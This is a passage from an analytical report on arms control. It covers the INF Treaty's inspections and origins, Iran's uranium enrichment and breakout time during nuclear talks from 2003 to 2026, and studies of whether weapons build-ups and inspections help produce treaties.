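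By this time, several Western leaders did not want to make the trade NATO had offered. In *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, Gassert, Geiger and Wentker summarise research on the reluctance of Kohl and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. Both feared that Europe would lose part of its American nuclear protection while the Soviet side kept its larger conventional forces. British officials had wanted the new missiles and had accepted arms control in order to get them.

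The zero option was difficult to withdraw because Reagan had offered it publicly. In February 1987 the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, told his West German counterpart that he had reservations about it, but that NATO could not reject it while the double-track decision stood. Reagan overruled opponents of the offer in his own administration. Unlike Nixon with the MIRV ban, he wanted his offer accepted.

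### Inspections and the advantages of a complete ban

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States destroyed 846, of which 234 were Pershing IIs, 443 were cruise missiles and 169 were older Pershings.

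The missiles eliminated by the INF Treaty made up only 3 or 4 per cent of the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. The treaty did not cover sea-launched or air-launched missiles, so the American navy kept its Tomahawks, on which the ground-launched version was based. Each side could also remove the warheads before destroying a missile. Still, the competition did not immediately shift to a related category of weapons, as it had after the naval treaty of 1922.

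The inspections were the most intrusive that the superpowers had ever agreed to, and they worked in stages:

1. Each side declared how many missiles and launchers it had at every INF base and facility.
2. Inspectors visited the sites to check these figures.
3. They watched the destruction of the missiles and launchers.
4. They monitored the perimeter and exits of one missile factory on each side, at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and Magna in Utah.
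5. For ten years after the eliminations, they could inspect suspect sites and factories capable of making such missiles.

Some inspections came at short notice. The five NATO countries that hosted American missiles had to admit Soviet inspectors, and East Germany and Czechoslovakia had to admit American ones. Soviet negotiators often resisted these measures, but they accepted far more than they had in the test-ban talks, when even three inspections a year had been controversial.

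A complete ban made the inspectors' task easier. If the treaty had allowed 75 mobile SS-20 launchers, as Nitze had suggested, an inspector who found one would have learned little without knowing where the other 74 were, and the Soviets could have moved or hidden them between counts. Under a ban, a single SS-20 found after the elimination period would prove a violation. A cap would also have allowed the factories, test flights and crews needed to maintain the permitted force, any of which could have helped conceal a larger one. Gerard Smith had made a similar case in 1969 for halting all missile construction and MIRV testing.

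The ban left some ambiguity. The SS-20's first stage was practically identical to that of the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed, and the Soviets made both at the same plant. They disclosed this only in the last weeks of the negotiations. Bohlen and colleagues think the problem would have wrecked the treaty if the two sides had not found a way to check what left the factory.

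Both sides could also tolerate some uncertainty because a breakout would have brought only a limited advantage. Even if one side had hidden some intermediate-range missiles, the other's long-range weapons could still have deterred an attack. The superpowers therefore had a long time to respond relative to the danger, although their European allies had more reason to worry.

### Did deployment cause the treaty?

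Bohlen and colleagues find it hard to believe that the talks would have ended as they did without the American deployment. They conclude that Soviet leaders preferred giving up all their INF missiles to facing the new American ones and accepting them in a treaty. Two of the authors, William Burns and John Woodworth, served on the American delegation, so they had some reason to credit NATO's policy.

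Gorbachev's own words support them. He wrote in his memoirs that the treaty had removed "a pistol held to our head". Memoirs can be unreliable, but Gassert and colleagues cite a similar remark from 4 October 1986, when he was preparing for Reykjavik and called the Pershing II "a gun pressed to our temple". A week later he offered to remove all INF missiles from Europe. Soviet behaviour fits this particular concern about the Pershing II. The delegation had walked out over the Pershings rather than the cruise missiles, and in 1986 Soviet officials were prepared to allow some cruise missiles but no Pershings.

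The main rival explanation is that Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. He thought that reform at home required better relations abroad, and that the arms race was dangerous and ruinous for the Soviet economy. He also came to trust Reagan. According to research by Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton that Gassert and colleagues summarise, his experts told him in early 1987 that Reagan's missile defence would not be feasible in the foreseeable future. This gave him less reason to hold up an INF agreement in order to stop the missile defence programme.

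Savranskaya and Blanton also trace the change to before Gorbachev. Since the mid-1970s, Soviet military planners had recognised that a nuclear war in Europe would cancel their advantage in conventional forces. The chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, later promoted a Soviet version of the zero option. He did not expect the Americans to accept it, but if they did, the Soviet Union could rely on its conventional strength. On this account, Moscow had a military reason to accept the zero option that did not depend on the Pershing II. NATO's decision may even have delayed the change by leaving Soviet planners less room for new ideas.

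Moscow agreed to resume talks in January 1985, before Gorbachev took power and after the protests had weakened, so neither Gorbachev nor the protests can explain its return. The timing supports the article *The INF Treaty*, which credits NATO's deterrence and diplomacy with bringing Moscow back to the talks. But the Soviets also wanted to restrain Reagan's missile defence, which was part of the new talks, and Reagan had just won a second term. They may have returned as much for those reasons as because of the missiles in Europe.

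The cause of the Soviet concessions is harder to establish. NATO completed its Pershing deployment in late 1985, at about the time Gorbachev made his first important offers. We cannot tell from the dates alone whether he was reacting to the missiles or pursuing plans of his own. His predecessors had faced the same deployment from November 1983 without making comparable offers, which suggests the missiles were not enough by themselves.

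Gorbachev abandoned nearly every Soviet condition but never agreed to a treaty that would permanently allow the Pershing II. His wider aims probably explain why he conceded so much, and the American deployment explains what he wanted in return. Economic strain is consistent with this but does not easily explain why he chose INF first, since the treaty covered such a small part of the arsenal. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that he chose it because an agreement seemed within reach and would quickly improve relations with the West.

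The peace movements influenced both sides in less direct ways. They made the zero option attractive to Western governments, which needed a proposal that voters would support. They also encouraged Moscow to hold out until the end of 1983. In 1987 public enthusiasm for disarmament made it harder for Kohl and Thatcher to refuse the bargain. Reagan also badly needed a political success after the Iran-Contra scandal, in which his officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua.

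NATO's missiles were probably necessary for this treaty, because without them the West would have had little to exchange for the SS-20s. It is less clear that NATO had to deploy them. The threat alone did not work before November 1983, while Soviet leaders still hoped that protesters would stop the missiles. If Gorbachev had come to power two years earlier, he might have made the trade before any American missile arrived. But a Soviet leader like his predecessors might have left both forces in place for many years.

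Deployment at least did not lead to a higher ceiling. The 1982 "walk in the woods" compromise would have left the Soviet Union with 165 SS-20s, carrying 495 warheads, and the United States with 300 cruise missiles. By rejecting it, the two sides eventually got a much better agreement, although accepting it might also have led to further cuts once Gorbachev took power.

### The price of waiting

The United States spent about $10 billion on the deployment. For about 15 months, the superpowers held no formal negotiations on intermediate-range or long-range nuclear weapons. The missiles also made a crisis more dangerous by giving Soviet leaders less time to respond to an apparent attack.

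Gassert and colleagues explain a dispute over how long a Pershing II would take to reach its target. NATO's experts calculated about 15 to 20 minutes, while the Soviets and the peace movements said 5 to 8. Much of the difference came from slower Soviet detection, since the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, could confirm a launch only after about ten minutes. That would have left its leaders five to ten minutes to decide what to do. In a false alarm, they would have had very little time to discover the mistake. The Soviets also thought the missile could reach Moscow, which NATO disputed, so they had reason to fear losing their leaders in the first minutes of a war.

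The Pershing II's speed created both this danger and NATO's leverage. Moscow feared it more than the slower cruise missile and was therefore more eager to have it removed. The eventual treaty does not show that the gamble was safe, because NATO deployed a destabilising weapon without knowing that a leader like Gorbachev would come to power. If he had not, NATO governments would have had to live with the same risk for longer.

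### The end of the treaty

Regular inspections ended in 2001. From 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile. Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, just below the limit. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, also citing China's missiles, which the treaty did not restrict. Woodworth (2019), the former deputy negotiator, worried that American policy was coming to rely on deterrence alone. Russia said at first that it would not deploy missiles the treaty had banned in regions where the United States had none, but on 4 August 2025 it announced that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits.

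## Iran's uranium enrichment during two decades of talks

Iran has no nuclear weapons and denies wanting any, so its negotiations have been about how quickly it could make one, whereas the INF Treaty dealt with finished missiles that inspectors could count and destroy. The talks began in 2003 with Britain, France and Germany, and the United States, Russia and China joined later. Iran suspended or froze its uranium enrichment during some of these talks and expanded it during others, which allows a comparison of talks with and without a standstill.

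### Breakout time

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for weapons. A centrifuge separates the lighter uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas very fast. Each machine enriches the gas slightly, so engineers link many of them in groups called cascades.

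Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It is shorter if the country has more or better centrifuges, or already has partly enriched uranium. It limits how long other countries have to respond, as the speed of a breakout would under an agreement on AI.

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Turning F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste takes

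P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)],

and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The table applies this formula to 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 per cent enrichment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, uses 25 kilograms as its yardstick for one bomb. The estimates assume that each of Iran's first-generation IR-1 machines does 0.9 units of work a year. The waste is at 0.3 per cent in the first row, and in later rows at the level of the starting material one row above.

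| Starting material | Work units for one bomb | Time with 5,000 machines | Time with 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7% | 5,400 | 14 months | 7 months |
| 3.5% | 1,500 | 4 months | 2 months |
| 20% | 290 | 24 days | 12 days |
| 60% | 60 | 5 days | 2 to 3 days |

Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Enriching to a higher level can therefore shorten breakout time much more than doubling the number of centrifuges. These figures leave out the time needed to rearrange the cascades, and building a working weapon would take longer still.

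### The suspension of 2003–05

In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's board demanded a full account in September 2003, a few months after the United States invaded Iraq. Iran's leaders feared that the board would refer them to the UN Security Council. In October the British, French and German foreign ministers went to Tehran. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment, disclose its past work and accept wider inspections. In return, the Europeans promised to resist American pressure for a referral, and they did so at the board's next meeting.

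Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator and later its president, described the talks to a government council in a speech that an Iranian journal published in September 2005. The United States Institute of Peace's selection of excerpts, *Rouhani in his own words*, includes the speech's best-known passage. Rouhani said that Iran had suspended work only in areas where it had no technical problems, and that "by creating a calm environment, we were able to complete the work in Esfahan". The plant at Isfahan (or Esfahan) converted uranium concentrate into the gas that centrifuges need, so Iran prepared the raw material for enrichment while its centrifuges stood idle.

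The Washington Times (2006) reported the speech as a boast that Iran had duped the Europeans. That fairly describes what Rouhani claimed, but he was defending himself to officials who thought he had given away too much, so he had reason to exaggerate. He also maintained that Iran had suspended exactly what the IAEA's resolution required. The Europeans had obtained a halt to enrichment but no clear halt to the work that supplied it. A second agreement, in November 2004, also covered conversion, but by then Isfahan was nearly ready.

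Rouhani explained the benefit of finishing the work in a speech that the American government translated as *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* (Rouhani 2005). He argued that once Iran had the technology, other countries would see that they had no choice and start to work with Iran, as they had with Pakistan after it built a bomb. Japan had followed similar reasoning when it hurried to finish the battleship Mutsu before the Washington conference.

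Isfahan was probably not the main reason these talks failed. The Europeans wanted Iran to go without enrichment for years in return for reactors, guaranteed fuel and trade. In March 2005 Iran instead proposed starting with about 3,000 centrifuges under inspection, and the Europeans refused. Rouhani thought France and Germany might have accepted some enrichment if the United States and Britain had not objected. Iran restarted conversion in August 2005 and enrichment early in 2006. Despite its gaps, the suspension had kept Iran to a small number of centrifuges for more than two years.

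### Centrifuges against sanctions, 2006–13

The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and in December it began imposing sanctions. For years the United States refused to join full negotiations until Iran stopped enriching, which Iran refused to do, so the talks that did take place went ahead without a freeze on enrichment.

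The Jewish Press (2013) quotes the IAEA's count for May 2007, when eight cascades of 164 machines each were running at Natanz. The Arms Control Association gives the number of machines at Natanz and the number running at Fordow, Iran's second plant, when the freeze began. The other figures come from IAEA reports.

| | Centrifuges installed | Centrifuges running |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2006 | 164 | 164 |
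| May 2007 | more than 1,600 | 1,312 |
| August 2009 | about 8,300 | about 4,600 |
| November 2013 | about 19,100 | about 9,900 |

In February 2010 Iran also began enriching to 20 per cent, saying that it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran.

A failed deal over fuel for that reactor shows how growth during talks can make an offer worthless. In October 2009 the United States, France and Russia offered to supply the fuel if Iran sent abroad 1,200 kilograms of its low-enriched uranium, about three-quarters of its stock. The rest would have been too little for a bomb. Iran backed out. In May 2010 it agreed with Brazil and Turkey to send out the same amount, but its stock had grown to about 2,400 kilograms. The remainder would have been enough for a bomb if Iran enriched it further, and the United States rejected the arrangement.

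By 2013 the United States and its partners had stopped insisting that Iran give up enrichment. The interim agreement of that November stated that a final settlement would include a "mutually defined" enrichment programme (Iran Watch, *Joint Plan of Action Signed in Geneva Between Iran and the P5+1*, 2013). Iran's expansion probably contributed to this change. Ending a programme of a few hundred machines had seemed realistic in 2005, but by 2013 Iran had 19,000, and few officials expected it to dismantle them.

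Iran's opponents had also been building leverage, through sanctions. In 2012 the European Union banned Iranian oil and the United States pressed other buyers to cut their purchases, and Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half. Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013 after promising to ease the country's isolation. Iran's expansion had won it a concession on principle but had also brought severe economic damage, and the sanctions had given its opponents something to trade for limits. A change in US policy also mattered, because President Barack Obama's officials had begun secret talks with Iran before Rouhani's election.

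### The interim agreement of November 2013

Iran and the six powers signed the Joint Plan of Action in Geneva on 24 November 2013. It was to last six months and they could renew it by mutual consent, according to Interfax's *Iran to take practical steps towards comprehensive solution of its nuclear problem*. The text in the Arms Control Association's *APPENDIX C* sets out the inspections and part of the relief. The main terms were these:

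| | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Nothing above 5 per cent |
| Existing 20 per cent uranium | Half kept as oxide for reactor fuel, the rest diluted to 5 per cent or less, and no plant to turn the oxide back into gas |
| New low-enriched uranium | Converted to oxide, so that the stock of gas would not grow |
| Centrifuges | No additional machines, and new ones built only to replace broken ones |
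| Arak reactor, a possible source of plutonium | No fuel and no start-up |
| Inspection | Daily access to Natanz and Fordow, and managed access to centrifuge workshops, uranium mines and mills |
| Sanctions | No new nuclear sanctions, no further push to cut Iran's oil sales, and some limits on trade in petrochemicals, gold and cars suspended |
| Money | $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen oil revenue, in instalments |

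Iran didn't have to dismantle its plants. It kept 15,420 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz, about 9,200 of them running, and 1,008 of a more advanced type that it had installed but not used for enrichment. It switched 328 centrifuges at a pilot plant from 20 per cent enrichment to 3.5 per cent, and limited four cascades at Fordow to 3.5 per cent as well.

This standstill protected the talks because it kept both sides from strengthening their positions, whether by adding centrifuges or by adding sanctions. Both could restart quickly, so neither risked much if the talks failed. Inspectors visited the plants every day and would soon have noticed a violation, and paying the money in instalments gave Iran a reason to keep complying. Diluting or converting the 20 per cent uranium also lengthened breakout time during the negotiations, which took much longer than six months and required several extensions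 of the agreement.

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the interim agreement a "historic mistake" because it eased pressure on Iran before Iran had given up any centrifuges. The final terms give this objection little support, since Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges after more than a year of partial relief. A better criticism is that Iran could continue its existing research on advanced centrifuges and so make technical progress during the talks, although inspectors could watch the work.

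### What the 2015 agreement limited

The parties concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Vienna on 14 July 2015. Iran accepted limits lasting 10 or 15 years in exchange for relief from most nuclear sanctions.

| | Before | Under the agreement | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | about 19,100 | 6,104 | 10 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | about 9,900 | 5,060, all IR-1 | 10 years |
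| Highest enrichment level | 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Low-enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Enrichment at Fordow | yes | no | 15 years |
| Breakout time | 2 to 3 months | about a year | about 10 years |

The breakout times in the last row are American estimates, and the earlier calculation roughly explains them. About 10,000 machines starting from 3.5 per cent uranium need two months. With 5,000 machines and a stock of only 300 kilograms, Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium, which takes more than a year. It would also have had to do this in front of inspectors or build a secret supply chain. To make a secret supply chain harder to build, the agreement gave the IAEA access to Iran's centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its uranium mines and mills for 25.

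Rouhani presented the result as a victory, claiming that Tehran had persuaded the powers to accept 6,000 centrifuges "in operation", according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. His figure seems to include about 1,000 machines at Fordow that could not enrich uranium. Even without them, Iran had secured more than the 3,000 machines it offered to start with in 2005. This comparison overstates Iran's gain, because Iran saw those 3,000 as a first step towards a much larger plant and accepted far stricter inspections in 2015. But the Europeans would probably have done better to explore the earlier offer while Iran had so few machines.

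### Enrichment to 60 per cent

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits. Iran waited a year and then exceeded the limits in stages. By the time talks on restoring the agreement opened in Vienna in April 2021, Iran had stopped allowing short-notice inspections. That month an explosion, widely attributed to Israel, damaged Natanz, and Iran responded by enriching to 60 per cent for the first time.

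Some Iranian officials thought the balance had shifted in their favour. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based abroad, quoted General Gholamreza Jalali, the head of civil defence, as claiming that the United States could now only "accept a nuclear Iran". Iran did not get that acceptance. Negotiators had a nearly complete text in 2022, but the talks stalled over Iranian demands, including that the IAEA close its investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. By then, Iran had removed more of the agency's cameras.

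The expansion made the old limits harder to restore. Kelsey Davenport, an analyst at the Arms Control Association, thinks that reviving the agreement had not been technically or politically viable for several years before it ended, but credits it, in *Averting a Nuclear Crisis with Iran Post-Snapback*, with providing a framework for talks. Iran could have put its advanced centrifuges in storage and shipped out its uranium, but its engineers would have kept what they had learned. Restoring the old limits would therefore have given less than a year of warning.

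Iran expanded its enrichment in response to an American breach, so the expansion was not solely to blame for the failure. Iran also wanted a guarantee that the next president would not withdraw again, which the Biden administration could not give. This was another instance of the commitment problem, in which American promises were in doubt.

### Negotiations and air strikes, 2025–26

Trump returned to office in 2025 and opened new talks with Iran in April, but Iran kept enriching uranium. When inspectors last had access to its stockpile, Iran had 972 pounds (441 kilograms) enriched to 60 per cent, over 50 per cent more than in February, according to ThePrint's *60% uranium enrichment*. A summary of the House of Commons Library's *Israel-Iran 2025* (2025) puts Iran's breakout time by June at close to zero.

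On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and the agency planned to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of the planned inspection, two days before the sixth round of talks was due to start, and the United States later joined the attack.

Iran's build-up had made a preventive attack more likely. It had left other states only days to respond to a breakout, which is the kind of sudden shift that leads to war in Powell's model. Some of the uranium may have served as a bargaining chip, but Israel treated it as an immediate threat. Enrichment does not fully explain the decision to attack, though. The two sides were still talking, inspectors were still in Iran, and Israel had long argued for force. Washington had also come to demand an end to all enrichment, which Iran had refused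 since 2005.

The three European powers then tried to obtain a standstill. Under the 2015 agreement they could trigger a "snapback", which would restore UN sanctions after 30 days. According to a statement by the British foreign secretary (Cooper, 2025), they offered in July to postpone this if Iran resumed negotiations, complied with its IAEA obligations and addressed concerns about its highly enriched uranium. Iran did not meet these conditions, and the three powers triggered the snapback on 28 August. When UN sanctions returned in September, Iran said it would suspend cooperation with the IAEA (Davenport, 2025).

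American and Iranian officials met again in February 2026. According to PBS, the IAEA could see activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not determine its purpose without access. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, advised the negotiators on verification in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. Two days after the second meeting, Israel and the United States attacked again. They said they wanted regime change and were targeting Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). Continued enrichment is a weaker explanation for this war than for the first, because the main plants were already out of action. Iran still had a stock of uranium that nobody outside the country could account for.

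### A standstill without a baseline

A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum that Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June 2026. It allowed 60 days to negotiate a final deal and included a new standstill. According to Axios' *READ* (2026), a transcript of the text as an American official read it to reporters, Iran would maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear programme, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no additional forces to the region. The two governments also agreed that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, but they had yet to settle the method.

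Like the interim agreement of 2013, this would have stopped both build-ups. But inspectors in 2026 did not know what had survived the bombing, whereas in 2013 they knew almost exactly how many machines Iran had. Darya Dolzikova of RUSI, a British defence institute, considers the wording odd for this reason. She argues in *The Nuclear Question* that an explicit halt to enrichment, or a promise not to repair or advance the programme, would have been much more reassuring. She also thinks a final deal would first require an extensive survey of what remained, ideally by the IAEA. Small Wars Journal's *Trust, Then Verify Later* (2026) is more favourable, judging the text stronger than an earlier leaked draft, partly because it names on-site dilution under IAEA supervision. Both assessments can be right, since the memorandum set a sensible aim for the final deal but included no way to check the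 standstill in the meantime.

A small hidden plant with a single cascade of 170 advanced centrifuges could turn 60 per cent uranium into enough material for a bomb in about a month, assuming each machine does five times the work of an IR-1. Dawn's *US seeks deal to prevent Iran acquiring nuclear arsenal* reported in May that Iran had an unknown number of such machines in unknown places. Before the war, a limit on declared plants would have covered nearly all the known machines. Now inspectors would have to search for equipment that Iran could conceal.

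Trump softened his position in a June interview, suggesting that he would accept a 15-year suspension of enrichment instead of a permanent ban (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). Iran wanted a shorter suspension. By then Iran had lost most of its ability to enrich, and its closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for the world's oil, probably gave it more leverage than enrichment did.

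The standstill had little time to work because fighting over the strait resumed within weeks. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said there was no plan to let inspectors into the bombed sites before a final agreement. By late August there were no talks on ending the conflict, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026).

On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that Iran's last known stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent would be enough for 10 weapons if enriched further. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remains at one site. According to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali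 Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could block any action.

The air strikes did more damage to Iran's plants than any agreement had. RFE/RL reports that they destroyed the above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz and Iran's only uranium conversion facilities, and badly damaged the other two enrichment plants. The strikes also ended most of the inspections on which any new limit would depend. In September inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant. In a report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material, and asked for "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)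 reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

Iran's security chief repeated in November that the country would not send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. On 1 December a Qatari official said mediators were still trying to revive the US-Iran talks, which The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) described as deadlocked for months. US Vice-President JD Vance had written to the security chief in late October that any negotiations must include the nuclear question. On 3 December Vance met officials from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates to coordinate their contacts with Tehran, according to Heute's *USA suchen Ausweg aus Iran-Konflikt*.

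## How verifiability and stakes change the outcome: studies across cases

The five histories so far give mixed evidence on whether building during talks helps or harms a limit. Researchers have compared such cases to find out whether a build-up gives negotiators leverage, and how much that depends on whether the resulting limit can be verified.

### Did weapons programmes produce treaties?

Americans who favour building weapons during talks usually point to treaties that followed a build-up. In *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, Woolf (2020), a nuclear specialist at the Congressional Research Service, examined four of them: the ABM Treaty of 1972, the INF Treaty of 1987, and the START and START II treaties on long-range weapons of 1991 and 1993. She checked whether the timing was consistent with the build-ups having led to the treaties, and what else might have influenced Moscow. She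 concluded that weapons spending sometimes came before a treaty but was never the only cause, and in some cases may have been unnecessary.

Her best evidence comes from START. American defence spending rose by 34 per cent between 1981 and 1986, but the negotiators made no progress in those years, and the Soviets walked out in 1983. The talks took nine years, partly because the two sides had to agree on how to count the new American weapons. The spending did not bring quick results, though this doesn't rule out a delayed effect, since missiles and submarines take years to build.

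American strength clearly produced favourable terms in START II, but a party that signs because it is weak has a reason to withdraw once it recovers. Russia was short of money and agreed to give up all its land-based missiles with multiple warheads, including the heavy SS-18, which the United States had been trying to eliminate for 20 years. But the treaty never took effect. Russia abandoned it in 2002, when the United States left the ABM Treaty, and kept its SS-18s.

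*The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?* (2025), by the former Pentagon official David Cooper, draws the opposite conclusion from three of the same treaties. Cooper reviewed the ABM, INF and START talks and interviewed American officials who had worked on them, one of whom called the INF deployments "absolutely essential". He finds "compelling circumstantial evidence" that leverage was a key factor, and recommends a limited American build-up to bring Russia and China into negotiations. The officials knew the talks well, but they could only infer Soviet motives, and they had some reason to credit a policy they had carried out.

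In response to Woolf, Cooper argues that Gorbachev's rise explains neither the ABM Treaty nor the Soviet return to talks in January 1985. He also makes the more speculative argument that the cost of the arms race may have helped Gorbachev rise, which would make the change of leader partly a result of the American build-up.

Cooper's most persuasive evidence concerns proposals for a freeze. In 1967, when the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons, President Johnson proposed freezing both arsenals, and the Soviets refused. Cooper judges that the Soviets were ahead by the early 1980s. They now supported a freeze, and Reagan opposed it. This reversal is consistent with the idea that a freeze favours whoever is ahead when it begins. It shows that relative strength shapes what each side asks for, but not that a build-up leads to a treaty.

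The table compares how the two authors count each programme.

| | Cooper | Woolf | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard missile defence | helped to produce the ABM Treaty | doubtful, because Congress nearly cancelled it | one site, soon closed |
| MIRVs | helped to produce the ABM Treaty | not counted | deployed, with no limit on warheads in 1972 |
| Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe | essential to the INF Treaty | Gorbachev mattered at least as much | destroyed |
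| MX, a ten-warhead missile | helped to produce START | never a chip in START, given up in START II | deployed, and retired by 2005 |

They differ most over the MX. Cooper credits START with curtailing the missile and cancelling its rail-mobile version and a smaller road-mobile missile, the Midgetman. Woolf finds no sign that the Reagan administration planned to cancel the MX, and notes that START did not restrain it. The dates fit Woolf's account better. Congress had limited the MX to 50 silos in 1985, and President George H. W. Bush cancelled the mobile missiles in September 1991 and January 1992, as the Soviet Union was collapsing.

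*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), by John D. Maurer (not the naval historian cited earlier), offers a third reading of the ABM Treaty. It argues that the Nixon administration was pursuing disarmament, stability and military advantage at the same time. If so, officials with quite different aims could all support the treaty, and it is hard to credit a single programme with producing it.

### Chips that nobody traded

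A list of successful treaties leaves out programmes that their sponsors called bargaining chips and then deployed. The tactic was familiar enough by the 1970s to be the subject of an academic article, *The bargaining chip and SALT* (Bresler and Gray, 1977). In *The bargaining chip theory*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in December 1982, a former negotiator wrote that supporters had described virtually every strategic weapon of the SALT decade as a bargaining chip, and that "all such systems were deployed in quantity". Cruise missiles were one example, and by then the United States planned to buy more than 8,500 of them.

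"All" is an overstatement, since the United States gave up most of Safeguard, but the complaint points to a real flaw in the case for leverage. Suppose governments start ten programmes as bargaining chips, trade two and deploy eight. Someone who looks for cases by starting from the treaties will see only the two that succeeded.

A fair count would also include periods of restraint, some of which Cooper describes. From the early 2010s, three American presidents replaced old nuclear weapons without expanding the arsenal and kept asking for talks, while Russia and China built up their arsenals and mostly declined. This is reasonable evidence that restraint alone does not bring rivals into negotiations. But the New START treaty of 2010 followed years of American cuts, although Cooper thinks it achieved little. Both approaches have been followed by some treaties and some failures, and there are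 too few cases to say which works more often.

### Treaties signed while arsenals grew

Woolf and Cooper try to explain why treaties are signed. *Overselling and Underperforming* (Trachtenberg, 2021) instead examines what the treaties achieved, comparing what officials had promised about each agreement from SALT I to New START with what Moscow did afterwards. Trachtenberg is vice president of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American institute sceptical of arms control.

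By his figures, the Soviet Union had about 2,500 strategic nuclear weapons in 1972 and more than 10,000 by the late 1980s. He therefore counts the ABM Treaty as a failure, because its supporters expected limits on missile defence to remove the need for more missiles, but the Soviet arsenal grew faster. He also cites a Congressional Budget Office finding that START would only return both arsenals to their levels of 1982, when the talks began. If so, the treaty would roughly reverse the build-up that took place during its nine years of negotiation.

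Trachtenberg shows that officials promised too much, but he compares arsenals with those promises rather than with what the two sides would have built without the treaties, so he does not show that the treaties made no difference. The United States was also adding warheads in the 1970s, so the growth in arsenals was not simply a Soviet abuse of American restraint.

A later paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the negotiating process. The INF Treaty gives this some support, since the United States stayed in it for five years after first publicly accusing Russia of a violation. Warhead numbers grew after SALT I without any cheating, because the agreement did not limit them.

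### Why inspection can make a deal impossible

Inspections would seem to solve much of this. If each side can see that the other has stopped, neither needs to trust it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so often refuse them. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A state that could arm in secret will keep to a limit only if others are likely to catch it in time.
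2. If satellites, spies and newspapers can do this from outside, the parties can sign a deal without inspectors.
3. If they cannot, the state has to let inspectors in.
4. Inspectors also learn other things, such as where its forces are and how weak they are.
5. If this knowledge would help a rival to attack or to win an arms race, the state will keep the inspectors out.
6. A deal is therefore possible only if some level of inspection is close enough to reassure one side and safe enough for the other.

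They set this out in a model in which state B might arm and state A watches it. Let λ be the chance that B's secret programme succeeds in a given period, k its cost, G what B gains if it succeeds, τ the chance that A detects it, and S what the two states save by having a deal. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, B has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected profit.

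Suppose that 100 is at stake. A conflict would leave A with 60 and B with 20 and waste the other 20, so S is 20. New weapons would raise B's share to 80, so G is 60. If a secret programme costs 2 and has a 20 per cent chance of success, A must have at least a 38 per cent chance of detecting it. The inspections must also be safe for B. If B threw the inspectors out and armed openly, it could expect about 30, so the deal fails if inspections would let A take more than 70 by attacking.

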